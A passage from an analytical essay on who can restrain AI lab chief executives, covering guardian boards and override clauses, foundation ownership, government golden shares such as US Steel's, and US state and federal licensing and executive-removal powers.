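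Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three have had a public crisis, a high proportion that doesn't account for how long each arrangement lasted. The one at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before it broke down, and the one OpenAI adopted in 2019 lasted about four. That makes two crises in roughly 25 years, or one every 12 or 13 years, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be half or double that.

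The paper also lacks a comparison group of similar companies without guardians. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis, which is plausible. But ordinary boards also destroy value, for example by overpaying for acquisitions or keeping a failing chief executive too long. An investor deciding whether guardians are worth the risk would want to know how often this happens at companies without them.

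Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. The paper documents its facts carefully, but readers should keep his role in mind when weighing its more colourful judgments.

The biggest problem is that the guardians lost in both cases. Unilever sold the Israeli business without the consent of Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff forced its directors to take Altman back. These guardians harmed their missions because other people could thwart them. One could as easily conclude that they needed more power, or at least that guardians should not start conflicts they lack the power to win.

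If an override clause had let Unilever dismiss Ben & Jerry's directors in July 2021, Unilever would probably have done so within weeks and renewed Zinger's licence. If the directors had foreseen this and said nothing, Zinger would have kept selling under the old licence. Either way, Unilever would have saved a lot of money and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the territories. If OpenAI's investors had held a similar power, they would have reinstated Altman even faster, or the directors would never have voted to dismiss him.

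The two cases give investors a good reason to want an override clause, but they give the public a weaker one, that it might deter guardians from attempts that are bound to backfire. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and say they do not know whether society is better off if investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians. They also doubt that OpenAI's present directors will soon repeat what the board did in 2023. They worry more about successors whom nobody can foresee, just as nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight its owner over the West Bank.

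### Foundations that coexist with investors

Self-appointed overseers have controlled some large listed companies for decades without this kind of crisis. The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, answers to a charitable trust that supports a school. The trust holds about 80% of the votes and can choose every director. Its trustees choose their own successors, and outside investors cannot remove them.

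Fried and Reiter attribute the calm to the trust's purpose. The school depends on Hershey's profits for most of its money, so the trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit for other goals. Hershey is also an ordinary company, not a public benefit corporation, so its directors must put shareholders first. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require the foundation to stop a profitable product.

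Even at Hershey, guardians and investors can disagree. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, arguing that a sale would hurt the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. The law scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that news of the plan had raised the share price by more than 25%, after adjusting for the wider market. Investors evidently thought Hershey would be worth much more without the trust in charge.

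The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is the more useful comparison, because its foundation has recently replaced a chief executive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's capital but about 77% of the votes. Its purposes are to give the company a stable basis for its business and to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and other scientific and humanitarian causes. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation achieves the first purpose simply by keeping control, while the others require the company to keep paying it dividends.

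In May 2025, after its share price had fallen by more than half in a year, Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. It gave the foundation's wishes as one of the reasons. In October the foundation demanded a bigger change of directors than the board wanted, and the chair and six other independent directors said they would step down. In November shareholders elected the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until 2016, to lead the new board.

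A body that chooses its own members had thus replaced a chief executive and then the board above his successor, and both changes lasted. The foundation had advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. It could outvote everyone else, its chair knew the business from the inside, and the chief executive was a hired manager whose investors had just lost a lot of money. No rival was offering to employ the entire staff. The foundation was also acting for commercial reasons. Its success is good evidence that a foundation can remove a failing chief executive, but little evidence about whether it can remove one who is making investors rich and whom it considers dangerous.

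Research on foundation-owned companies has a similar limit. The law scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied such companies in Denmark, where they are common. *Amoral Drift* summarises this and related work as finding that the companies are fairly profitable. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors stay separate from the managers but think of themselves as the "virtual owners" of the business.

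Neither lab fits that description well. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two have little separation. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but *Amoral Drift* doubts that people on one-year terms will come to feel like owners. In any case, profit is the wrong test for a safety guardian. These findings should reassure investors that a foundation need not ruin a company, but the public cannot learn from them whether a foundation would restrain one.

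The OpenAI Foundation may also resemble Novo Nordisk's more than Fried and Reiter allow. It holds 26% of OpenAI, almost the same fraction as the Danish foundation holds of Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter accept that the stake reduces its directors' incentive to sacrifice profit, but only "on the margin". The shares are worth so much that the effect could be large. If so, OpenAI's overseers are more likely than in 2023 to intervene too little, and less likely to intervene too much.

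### How large a majority an override should need

Fried expects an override clause to work mainly as a threat. He told Gioino that the guardians will back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, but added that nobody has yet tested this at Anthropic. Such a retreat would be difficult to observe, because trustees who abandon a plan for fear of losing their positions are unlikely to announce it.

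He and Reiter do not expect investors to use the clause when humanity is really in danger, partly because they would fear public anger or government intervention. This is the weakest part of their case, because a lab's shareholders will rarely face a danger that everyone agrees on. They are more likely to face a sure loss of revenue, a few worried scientists and a chief executive who calls the worries exaggerated. Small shareholders also have little reason to feel responsible for the result, as in Hart and Zingales's account of takeovers.

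The larger the majority needed to overrule overseers, the smaller the group that can protect them. If overruling them takes 85% of all votes, any group with more than 15% can prevent it. If it takes two-thirds, the group needs more than a third. Fried and Reiter note that in February 2026 each of Anthropic's seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or nearly 14% together. Under an 85% rule with one vote per share, the founders and a few sympathetic investors could have kept the trustees in place even if all other shareholders had voted against them.

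The clause is also harder to use if its threshold is a share of all votes rather than of votes cast, because many small investors in listed companies never vote. If holders of 80% of the votes take part, they cannot meet a requirement for 85% of all votes even if they are unanimous. A lab could therefore advertise an override clause that investors could never use. If the clause required 85% of votes cast, a determined group of large funds might succeed.

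### Which shareholders should count

An override clause can protect only the people who can use it. Fried and Reiter defended Anthropic's clause in May 2026 as a protection for investors, but one reading of Anthropic's October filing suggests that founders and employees now hold the power to use it instead. If so, the clause does little for outside investors and discourages trustees from upsetting management. It weakens the trustees most when they are considering whether to remove a founder.

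A lab could deal with this by excluding some votes. The chief executive and his close relatives have a conflict of interest when the guardians have just dismissed him. Suppliers and rivals that own shares, such as Google at Anthropic, might want to influence the lab for their own reasons. Employees are the hardest case, because they know the most about the company but may be loyal to the person who hired them.

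The clause could require separate majorities of employees and outside investors instead of excluding employees. Investors angry about a delayed product, or staff angry about a dismissal, would then need the other group's support to remove the overseers. This rule would help in disputes where only one group is hostile, but it would not have saved OpenAI's directors in November 2023, when the two groups wanted the same thing.

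The clause could also count only shares held for at least a year. Otherwise an investor could buy a large stake during a crisis just to remove the guardians. Anthropic's trust agreement already applies a similar rule to shareholders who want to sue the trustees.

### What delay to impose

OpenAI's directors held out for five days, during which hardly anyone outside the boardroom learned what evidence they had. A waiting period of perhaps three to six months before an override vote would give guardians time to publish their reasons and let an outside investigator check them. The dismissal would stand in the meantime. Employees could still leave during the delay, so the lab would also need an interim chief executive they were willing to work for.

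Investors could fairly object that guardians might do irreversible damage in six months. The clause could therefore delay decisions that cannot be undone, such as selling a division or deleting a model, until after the vote. Postponing a product launch is expensive but reversible, so that decision could take effect at once.

The clause should also specify the effect of a successful vote. If the vote abolishes the institution, shareholders who think one set of trustees has behaved badly must choose between keeping them and having none. A better rule would remove the individual trustees, keep the institution and let someone other than the chief executive or the investors nominate replacements. The new trustees could then decide whether to reverse the chief executive's dismissal. Investors would have a remedy against trustees who behaved as Unilever believes Ben & Jerry's directors did, but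 they could not use it to reinstate a particular chief executive within days.

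## What a government golden share could do to a chief executive

Shareholders can overrule Anthropic's trustees, but they could not overrule a government that held a golden share, because a company cannot cancel such a share without its holder's consent. Governments in Britain, Brazil and China have long used golden shares to keep a say in private companies (Fortune, 2025), often after selling a state business. The share may be worth £1 and pay no dividend. Its power comes from a charter clause listing what the company may not do unless the holder agrees. Anthropic's Class T share resembles a privately held golden share, though its main power is to elect directors.

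### One share in US Steel

The United States acquired its first golden share in June 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review article *Tools of Statecraft* (2026). President Biden had blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying United States Steel for about $14 billion, on national security grounds. President Trump allowed the deal on condition that the companies sign a security agreement, under which US Steel issued the government one share of Class G preferred stock. The government cannot transfer the share and receives no dividends on it (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

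Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the charter clause, which lists ten kinds of decision that need written consent. Without that consent, US Steel may not move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, buy a significant American competitor, delay the investments Nippon promised, or let its average spot price fall below 85% of a market index. The company also needs consent until June 2027 to close its Granite City plant in Illinois, until June 2030 to cut base salaries, and until June 2035 to close its other plants. The other limits have no end date, and US Steel cannot delete them on its own because amending the charter also needs consent. Anything it does in breach of the clause is void.

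While Trump is president, consent must come from "Donald J. Trump" or someone he designates. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the power belongs to "whoever the president is", which does not match the wording. The difference may matter little in practice because those departments ultimately answer to the president, as Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment, told S&P Global (2025).

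The share also lets the government appoint and remove one director. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump gave that seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and named an under secretary of commerce to exercise the vetoes. The companies had said the seat was for an independent director, and Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel, but he works for the government.

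None of the ten decisions concerns hiring or dismissing the chief executive. The pay clause only restricts cuts to employees' base salaries, although Techdirt says that Trump can veto executive pay. US Steel's chief executive must be an American citizen, but *Nippon Steel Corporation and U. S. Steel Finalize Historic Partnership* (2025) lists that rule under the security agreement, separately from the golden share. Nippon Steel had offered that commitment before Biden blocked the deal (Nippon Steel, 2025).

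The charter does protect the chief executive, Dave Burritt, in one unusual way. Ancora, an investment firm that owned US Steel shares, had campaigned to replace him with Alan Kestenbaum, a former head of the steelmaker Stelco. S&P Global reports that the charter bars Kestenbaum and anyone affiliated with Ancora from acting as Trump's designee, apparently to keep the veto away from Burritt's opponents.

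The government used the share within three months. US Steel told workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November 2025 but that it would keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned Burritt that the administration would not allow the shutdown, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). US Steel dropped the plan on 19 September. The company might have argued that it needed no consent because the charter allows temporary idling, but it evidently preferred not to fight the government over one plant.

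### Chief executives who must be British

The British government holds a £1 special share in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The company's articles of association, as amended in May 2025, require the chief executive and a majority of the directors to be British nationals (BAE Systems, 2025). A chief executive who stops being a British national loses the job immediately, without a vote.

BAE's board chooses the chief executive and can appoint any British national. The government's share only prevents the company from changing the nationality rule without the written consent of the minister who holds it. The minister can attend shareholder meetings but cannot vote. The government could also appoint a director until the early 2000s, when it gave up that right and BAE Systems announced the end of a rule that every executive director had to be British.

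The government holds a similar special share in Rolls-Royce, which makes reactors for nuclear submarines. The share protects the company's rules on directors' nationality, and Rolls-Royce also needs the government's consent to wind itself up or to sell a quarter or more of its nuclear business or of the whole group. The government has 20 business days to object to any change to the definitions in the company's articles. It must act reasonably and in good faith, and if it does not reply, the company can go ahead. At both companies, the minister can end the arrangement at any time by making the company redeem the share at face value.

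Each of these powers affects a chief executive differently. A veto over selling a factory may ruin his plans but leaves him in his job. A government director can vote to dismiss him, but at US Steel, where Nippon can appoint up to eight directors, that vote would rarely decide the outcome. A nationality rule can remove him at once, but only if he changes nationality.

### China's small stakes and Europe's limits

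China's version of the golden share is the "special management share". A state-backed fund typically buys about 1% of a technology company's subsidiary and receives a board seat and a say over content. In April 2021, one such investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested that the arrangement covers only the business behind Douyin, its Chinese counterpart. In May 2021, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced that he would step down as chief executive, but no public evidence links the new director to his decision.

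The Chinese government can discipline a founder without owning a share in the company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A board seat probably gives officials earlier information and a quieter way to object.

In the European Union, the Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares since 2002, including Britain's share in the airport operator BAA. The court reasoned that special government rights discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. A government can still justify these rights by a public interest such as energy security, but the rights must go no further than necessary, rest on precise criteria that investors know in advance, and be open to challenge in court. France lost a case over the oil company Elf Aquitaine because its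 minister could refuse large shareholdings without stated criteria. Belgium won on the same day because its minister could oppose only certain decisions about gas and pipeline networks, had a short deadline, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

US Steel's clause would probably fail that test, because it specifies the decisions but not the grounds on which the president may refuse them. American courts would be much less demanding. *Tools of Statecraft* explains that they cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. They can review the agreement's terms, but only against the threat as the president has defined it. A company could still argue that the terms violated its constitutional rights.

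### Public stakes in AI companies

There are few proposals for a true golden share in a frontier lab. Most of the debate in 2025 and 2026 has been about ordinary shares and how the public might profit from them. Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, and OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By July, he was reportedly offering 5% of OpenAI. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were at a very early stage (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The offer depended on Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta giving up similar stakes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

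Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, with a bill to claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to Americans (Wu, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, 2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes Sanders as saying that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the idea, according to Fortune (2026).

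Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Microsoft and Meta reportedly showed little interest, and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* also relays the view that the plan would be very difficult to sell to companies other than OpenAI. An essay on Schneier on Security, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed public ownership as a fallback if investors rejected the companies. Investors have since bought Anthropic's shares, so that condition is not currently met for Anthropic.

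A 5% stake would give the government almost no power over Altman, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and removing one takes two-thirds of the votes. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote. Half of the Class A shares would carry about 25%, but those votes could not be used to elect the Trust's four directors. Sanders would also need the board seats, or a law that overrode the companies' charters.

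Ordinary shares would also give the government a reason to regulate the labs leniently. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether OpenAI released a model. At OpenAI's September valuation, a 5% stake would have been worth about $38 billion, so the government would lose nearly $4 billion if blocking a release cut the company's value by a tenth. A golden share that pays no dividends avoids this conflict, which is a good reason to consider the two ideas separately.

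### A US Steel clause in a lab's charter

Suppose a lab's charter required the government's consent to release a model above a certain capability level, send a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) abroad, sell the company, or weaken the lab's safety rules. The government would gain one of the four powers over a chief executive, the power to block decisions. It would also get advance notice, since the lab would have to ask first.

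If a golden share let the government appoint one director of Anthropic, the government would gain very little power to choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect a majority of the board, and the government could not itself dismiss Amodei.

The clause would also be harder to enforce at a lab than at a steel company. US Steel can restart a plant that it closed without consent, but a lab cannot get back model weights it has published, even if its charter declares the publication void. The government would have to learn of a planned release in time to seek a court order. It would also have to answer requests for consent quickly, because a lab that releases a new model every few months could not wait indefinitely.

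A charter could go further and require the government's consent to dismiss or appoint the chief executive. Requiring consent for dismissal would protect any chief executive whom the president liked. In 2023, OpenAI's directors would have needed the White House's agreement to dismiss Altman, and he could have sought its support. If only appointments required consent, the directors could have dismissed Altman on their own, and the government could have refused to let the company reinstate him the following week. But the government could also reject candidates until the board chose the government's favourite, so the charter would have to limit the grounds for refusal.

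A citizenship rule like BAE's would not affect Altman or Amodei, who are both American. A rule that the chief executive must hold a security clearance sounds just as neutral, but it would let officials remove a chief executive by revoking the clearance. The government decides who keeps a clearance, and American courts seldom second-guess its decisions.

It's unclear how the government would obtain such a share. The law behind US Steel's golden share covers foreign investment, and a lab selling shares to Americans needs no approval under it. *Tools of Statecraft* notes that even a company under review can refuse the terms by abandoning its deal. Congress could pass a law, or the government could offer the lab something it wanted in exchange for the share, such as a contract or a loan. Tom's Hardware reports that the government obtained 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting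 grants into shares.

### Officials with their own reasons

The main objection is that officials may use a golden share for their own ends. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that governments with even small stakes consistently put politics before business. It cites Airbus, where French and German leaders responded to delays in the A380 airliner by bargaining over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, which helped it defeat a resolution that would have denied it double voting rights.

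Renault and Granite City are good examples of political interference, but neither involved a narrow golden share. France won at Renault by buying ordinary shares, whose votes it could use on any question. R Street calls the Granite City veto "nearly identical", but US Steel had agreed in writing to keep that plant open until 2027. Trump's description of his powers is stronger evidence for the objection. He said the share gave him "total control" over the relevant decisions at US Steel, according to an Atlantic Council interview with the political economist Sarah Bauerle Danzman. An official who regards ten listed vetoes as total control is likely to try to use them on decisions they don't cover.

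On 7 August 2025, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. The government owned no part of Intel at the time. Tan met Trump a few days later, and before the end of the month Intel agreed to let the government take a stake. Tan stayed on. It is impossible to know how much the stake helped him keep his job, but other chief executives could easily conclude that giving the government a stake is a way to keep theirs.

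Anthropic's disputes with the administration in 2026 show how much pressure officials can put on a company without owning any of it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the government's measures in March, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

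Yang (2026) reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that the two sides clashed again in June, over cybersecurity, and that Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. According to headlines on the same site, the White House called repeatedly to demand that Anthropic take down Fable 5, Anthropic refused, and the government then imposed export controls. The government lifted them around the end of the month.

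The two disputes support the objection to different degrees. The Pentagon was punishing a supplier for its terms of business, and a government that would do that might also use a golden share to punish a chief executive. The order over Fable 5 may have had a sound security purpose. Amodei had said a few days earlier that the government should be able to block or restrict dangerous new models. He and the White House disagreed about whether this model was dangerous enough, and they had no agreed procedure for settling the question.

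### Whether a written list is safer than a telephone call

Defenders of golden shares can reply that officials will pressure labs anyway, and that a short written list of powers is safer than informal demands. When Lutnick warned Burritt about Granite City, anyone could read the clause he relied on and see that it expired in 2027. In June 2026, he reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without prior approval, and OpenAI delayed the full launch at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman had no comparable clause, and outsiders could not tell what the government was entitled to ask for or when its objection would lapse.

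*Tools of Statecraft* makes a different case for golden shares, based on their flexibility. A company can try to talk the government out of a veto, but it can't negotiate over a fixed rule. That matters in AI, where a rule about dangerous models could be out of date within months. But the more room there is to negotiate, the more a chief executive gains by staying friendly with the president, and the less the written list protects him.

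The Belgian and Rolls-Royce arrangements suggest how to limit abuse while keeping some flexibility. The charter could name a public office instead of a politician, limit refusals to serious risks to safety or security, and treat silence after 20 business days as consent. The government could be required to publish its reasons, with secret details removed, and defend them in court. An official whom the president could not dismiss at will would be a better holder of the share than a presidential designee.

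A government director would be harder to make safe than consent rights alone. If a Pentagon lawyer had sat on Anthropic's board in 2026, he would have had to leave whenever the directors discussed suing the Pentagon, because the company could hardly have planned its case in front of him. Consent rights would let the government stop a dangerous release without sitting in on the board's other discussions.

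A golden share adds to the government's other powers without replacing them. If a court overturned a veto, officials could still cancel contracts, restrict exports or delay approvals until the lab gave in. Trump could promise not to, but he might not keep the promise for long, and it would not bind his successor. A lab considering a golden share should therefore ask Congress to make the share's listed procedure the only way for the government to stop a release on safety grounds. Congress might reasonably refuse, because a list drawn up in 2026 could omit the danger that matters most in 2028.

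## How regulators could license AI companies or bar their executives

A regulator acts under a law that binds every lab in the country, whether or not the owners agree, while a government usually has to bargain for a golden share. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman, argued for regulation in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*, an article for The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI's board hoping its unusual structure would allow the company to govern itself. They concluded that nobody can enforce self-regulation against the pull of enormous profits, even at a company full of well-meaning people, and that governments have to regulate the labs.

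Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine that an outside law firm's review had not found that product safety concerns led to the dismissal. If the review is right, the episode shows less about safety than some readers assumed. Toner and McCauley's main point still holds, because the board lost to staff and investors whatever its reasons were. Whether a regulator would do better depends on what the law lets it control.

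### Models, companies and people

A regulator can control the release of a particular model, a company's permission to operate, or a person's right to run the company. American law already gives regulators all three kinds of power in other industries.

| | Releasing a product | Operating a company's plant | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | New drugs | Nuclear reactors | Banks |
| Trigger | A company wants to sell a drug | A company wants to run a reactor, or has broken the terms of its licence | An agency suspects an executive of misconduct |
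| Evidence | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | The company must show that the public will be adequately protected; to revoke a licence, the agency must show a breach or a false statement | The agency must prove misconduct, its effect and the executive's culpability |
| Decision | Food and Drug Administration | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A federal banking agency, after a hearing |
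| Appeal | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court |
| Penalty for disobeying | Seizure, injunction or prosecution | Fines, closure or prosecution | A fine of up to $1 million, five years in prison, or both |

Approving products and removing executives differ in who bears the burden of proof and in the effect of delay. A drug company has to persuade the agency to approve its drug, and it cannot sell the drug until the agency does. A bank's chief executive normally stays in office until the agency has proved its case for removal. If AI were regulated in these ways, slow approval of models would hold up the labs, and a dangerous executive would stay in charge while the regulator built its case.

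Regulatory restrictions on a company can also lead to its chief executive's departure. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The bank agreed to replace four directors that year. Its chief executive, Tim Sloan, left in March 2019 under heavy pressure from regulators and Congress, though he was not formally removed. The cap lasted until June 2025. A board that might otherwise hesitate to dismiss a popular chief executive will find the decision easier if keeping him prevents the company from growing.

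### What California and New York require

No American state licenses frontier labs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

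New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version does not.

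The think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this approach, in which labs write and publish their own safety frameworks (*Toward a Federal Framework*). These are disclosure duties. Neither state can refuse permission for a release, and a lab can comply with that part of the law by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. False statements are violations, which gives a chief executive some reason to be careful about what the company promises. But the fines are small relative to a large lab's revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it would earn back a $1 million penalty in about 16 minutes.

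### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over what a lab must do before releasing a model and who does the testing.

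The least demanding proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes its purpose as federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so although the regulator could block a model, it could not hold every lab to the same written rules in advance.

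Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need a true licence for each advanced model, meaning approval before release. Independent organisations would test the models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would require models to meet government standards, place government evaluators inside the labs, and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI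 Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

The SAFE draft covers earlier stages of a lab's work than the other two. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to forbid fully automated AI research. The nearest precedent is the cap on Wells Fargo, which also limited a company's growth and let its management decide how to comply.

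Most of the SAFE draft would take effect after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, which is unlikely, labs would not face the main requirements until July 2028. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them after 3 January.

Other proposals vary widely. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill presents the programme mainly as a way to gather evidence for later regulation (U.S. Congress, 2025). A bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies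 (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

The Trump administration has been deciding on model releases without any such law. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of the delayed GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as licensing in practice, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. Under formal rules, a lab would at least know what it has to prove and get a decision it could challenge in court.

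As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three proposals would give the regulator a say in who runs a lab. Under any of them, a chief executive whose model the government had blocked could keep his job and try again with another model.

### What a state licence could add

California nearly created a specialised regulator in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to oversee their development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted in its analysis of SB 53.

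A state licensing law could let regulators refuse a lab permission to do business in the state, which the disclosure laws do not. It could cover labs headquartered elsewhere, because a state can regulate products sold to its residents, within constitutional limits on burdening trade between states. Few labs would give up customers in California or New York to avoid a licence.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee AI labs under the RAISE Act, has licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015. Applicants must submit background reports on their principal officers, and the department considers the applicant's character and general fitness as well as its finances. The legislature could extend this approach to AI labs. The department's officials already know how to apply it, though they would need to hire people who understand the models.

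Congress could block state AI rules, because under the Constitution valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A federal statute may set minimum standards that states can add to, or it may bar them from adding stricter rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, included a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The override would have covered a state licence to train models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

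The June draft would have given states something in return by allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas three state laws capped them at $1 million to $3 million in total (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). But in September a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

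The president cannot repeal a state law by himself. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the fight over state AI laws, during which Trump issued an executive order that month. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but judges would still decide whether they conflict with the Constitution or an act of Congress.

### How bank regulators remove an executive

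Banking law gives American regulators their most developed power to remove a chief executive. To use it, a federal banking agency must prove three things under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the United States Code.

- **Misconduct:** the executive broke a law or a regulatory order, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty.
- **Effect:** the bank suffered or will probably suffer loss or other damage, the conduct harmed or could harm depositors' interests, or the executive gained from it.
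- **Culpability:** the conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety and soundness.

The agency first serves a notice setting out its case. An administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision, and the agency then makes the final decision. The executive can ask a federal appeals court to review it. If waiting would endanger the bank or its depositors, the agency can suspend the executive at once. The executive then has ten days to ask a federal district court to lift the suspension.

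A removal order normally bars an executive from working at any insured bank without regulators' consent and from voting for a bank's directors. If Congress applied the voting ban to AI, an order against a founder who controls his lab, such as Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, would prevent him from using his votes to install a loyal successor.

John Stumpf, who ran Wells Fargo during the accounts scandal, is the best-known chief executive to receive such a ban. He resigned in October 2016 and in January 2020 accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. The ban may deter other bankers, but it came more than three years after he left Wells Fargo, too late to affect how he ran it.

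### Approving a chief executive in advance

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, a bank must get regulators' approval before its chief executive takes the job. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, integrity, reputation, competence and financial soundness. They can refuse if they are not satisfied that the person is fit and proper, which is much easier than proving misconduct.

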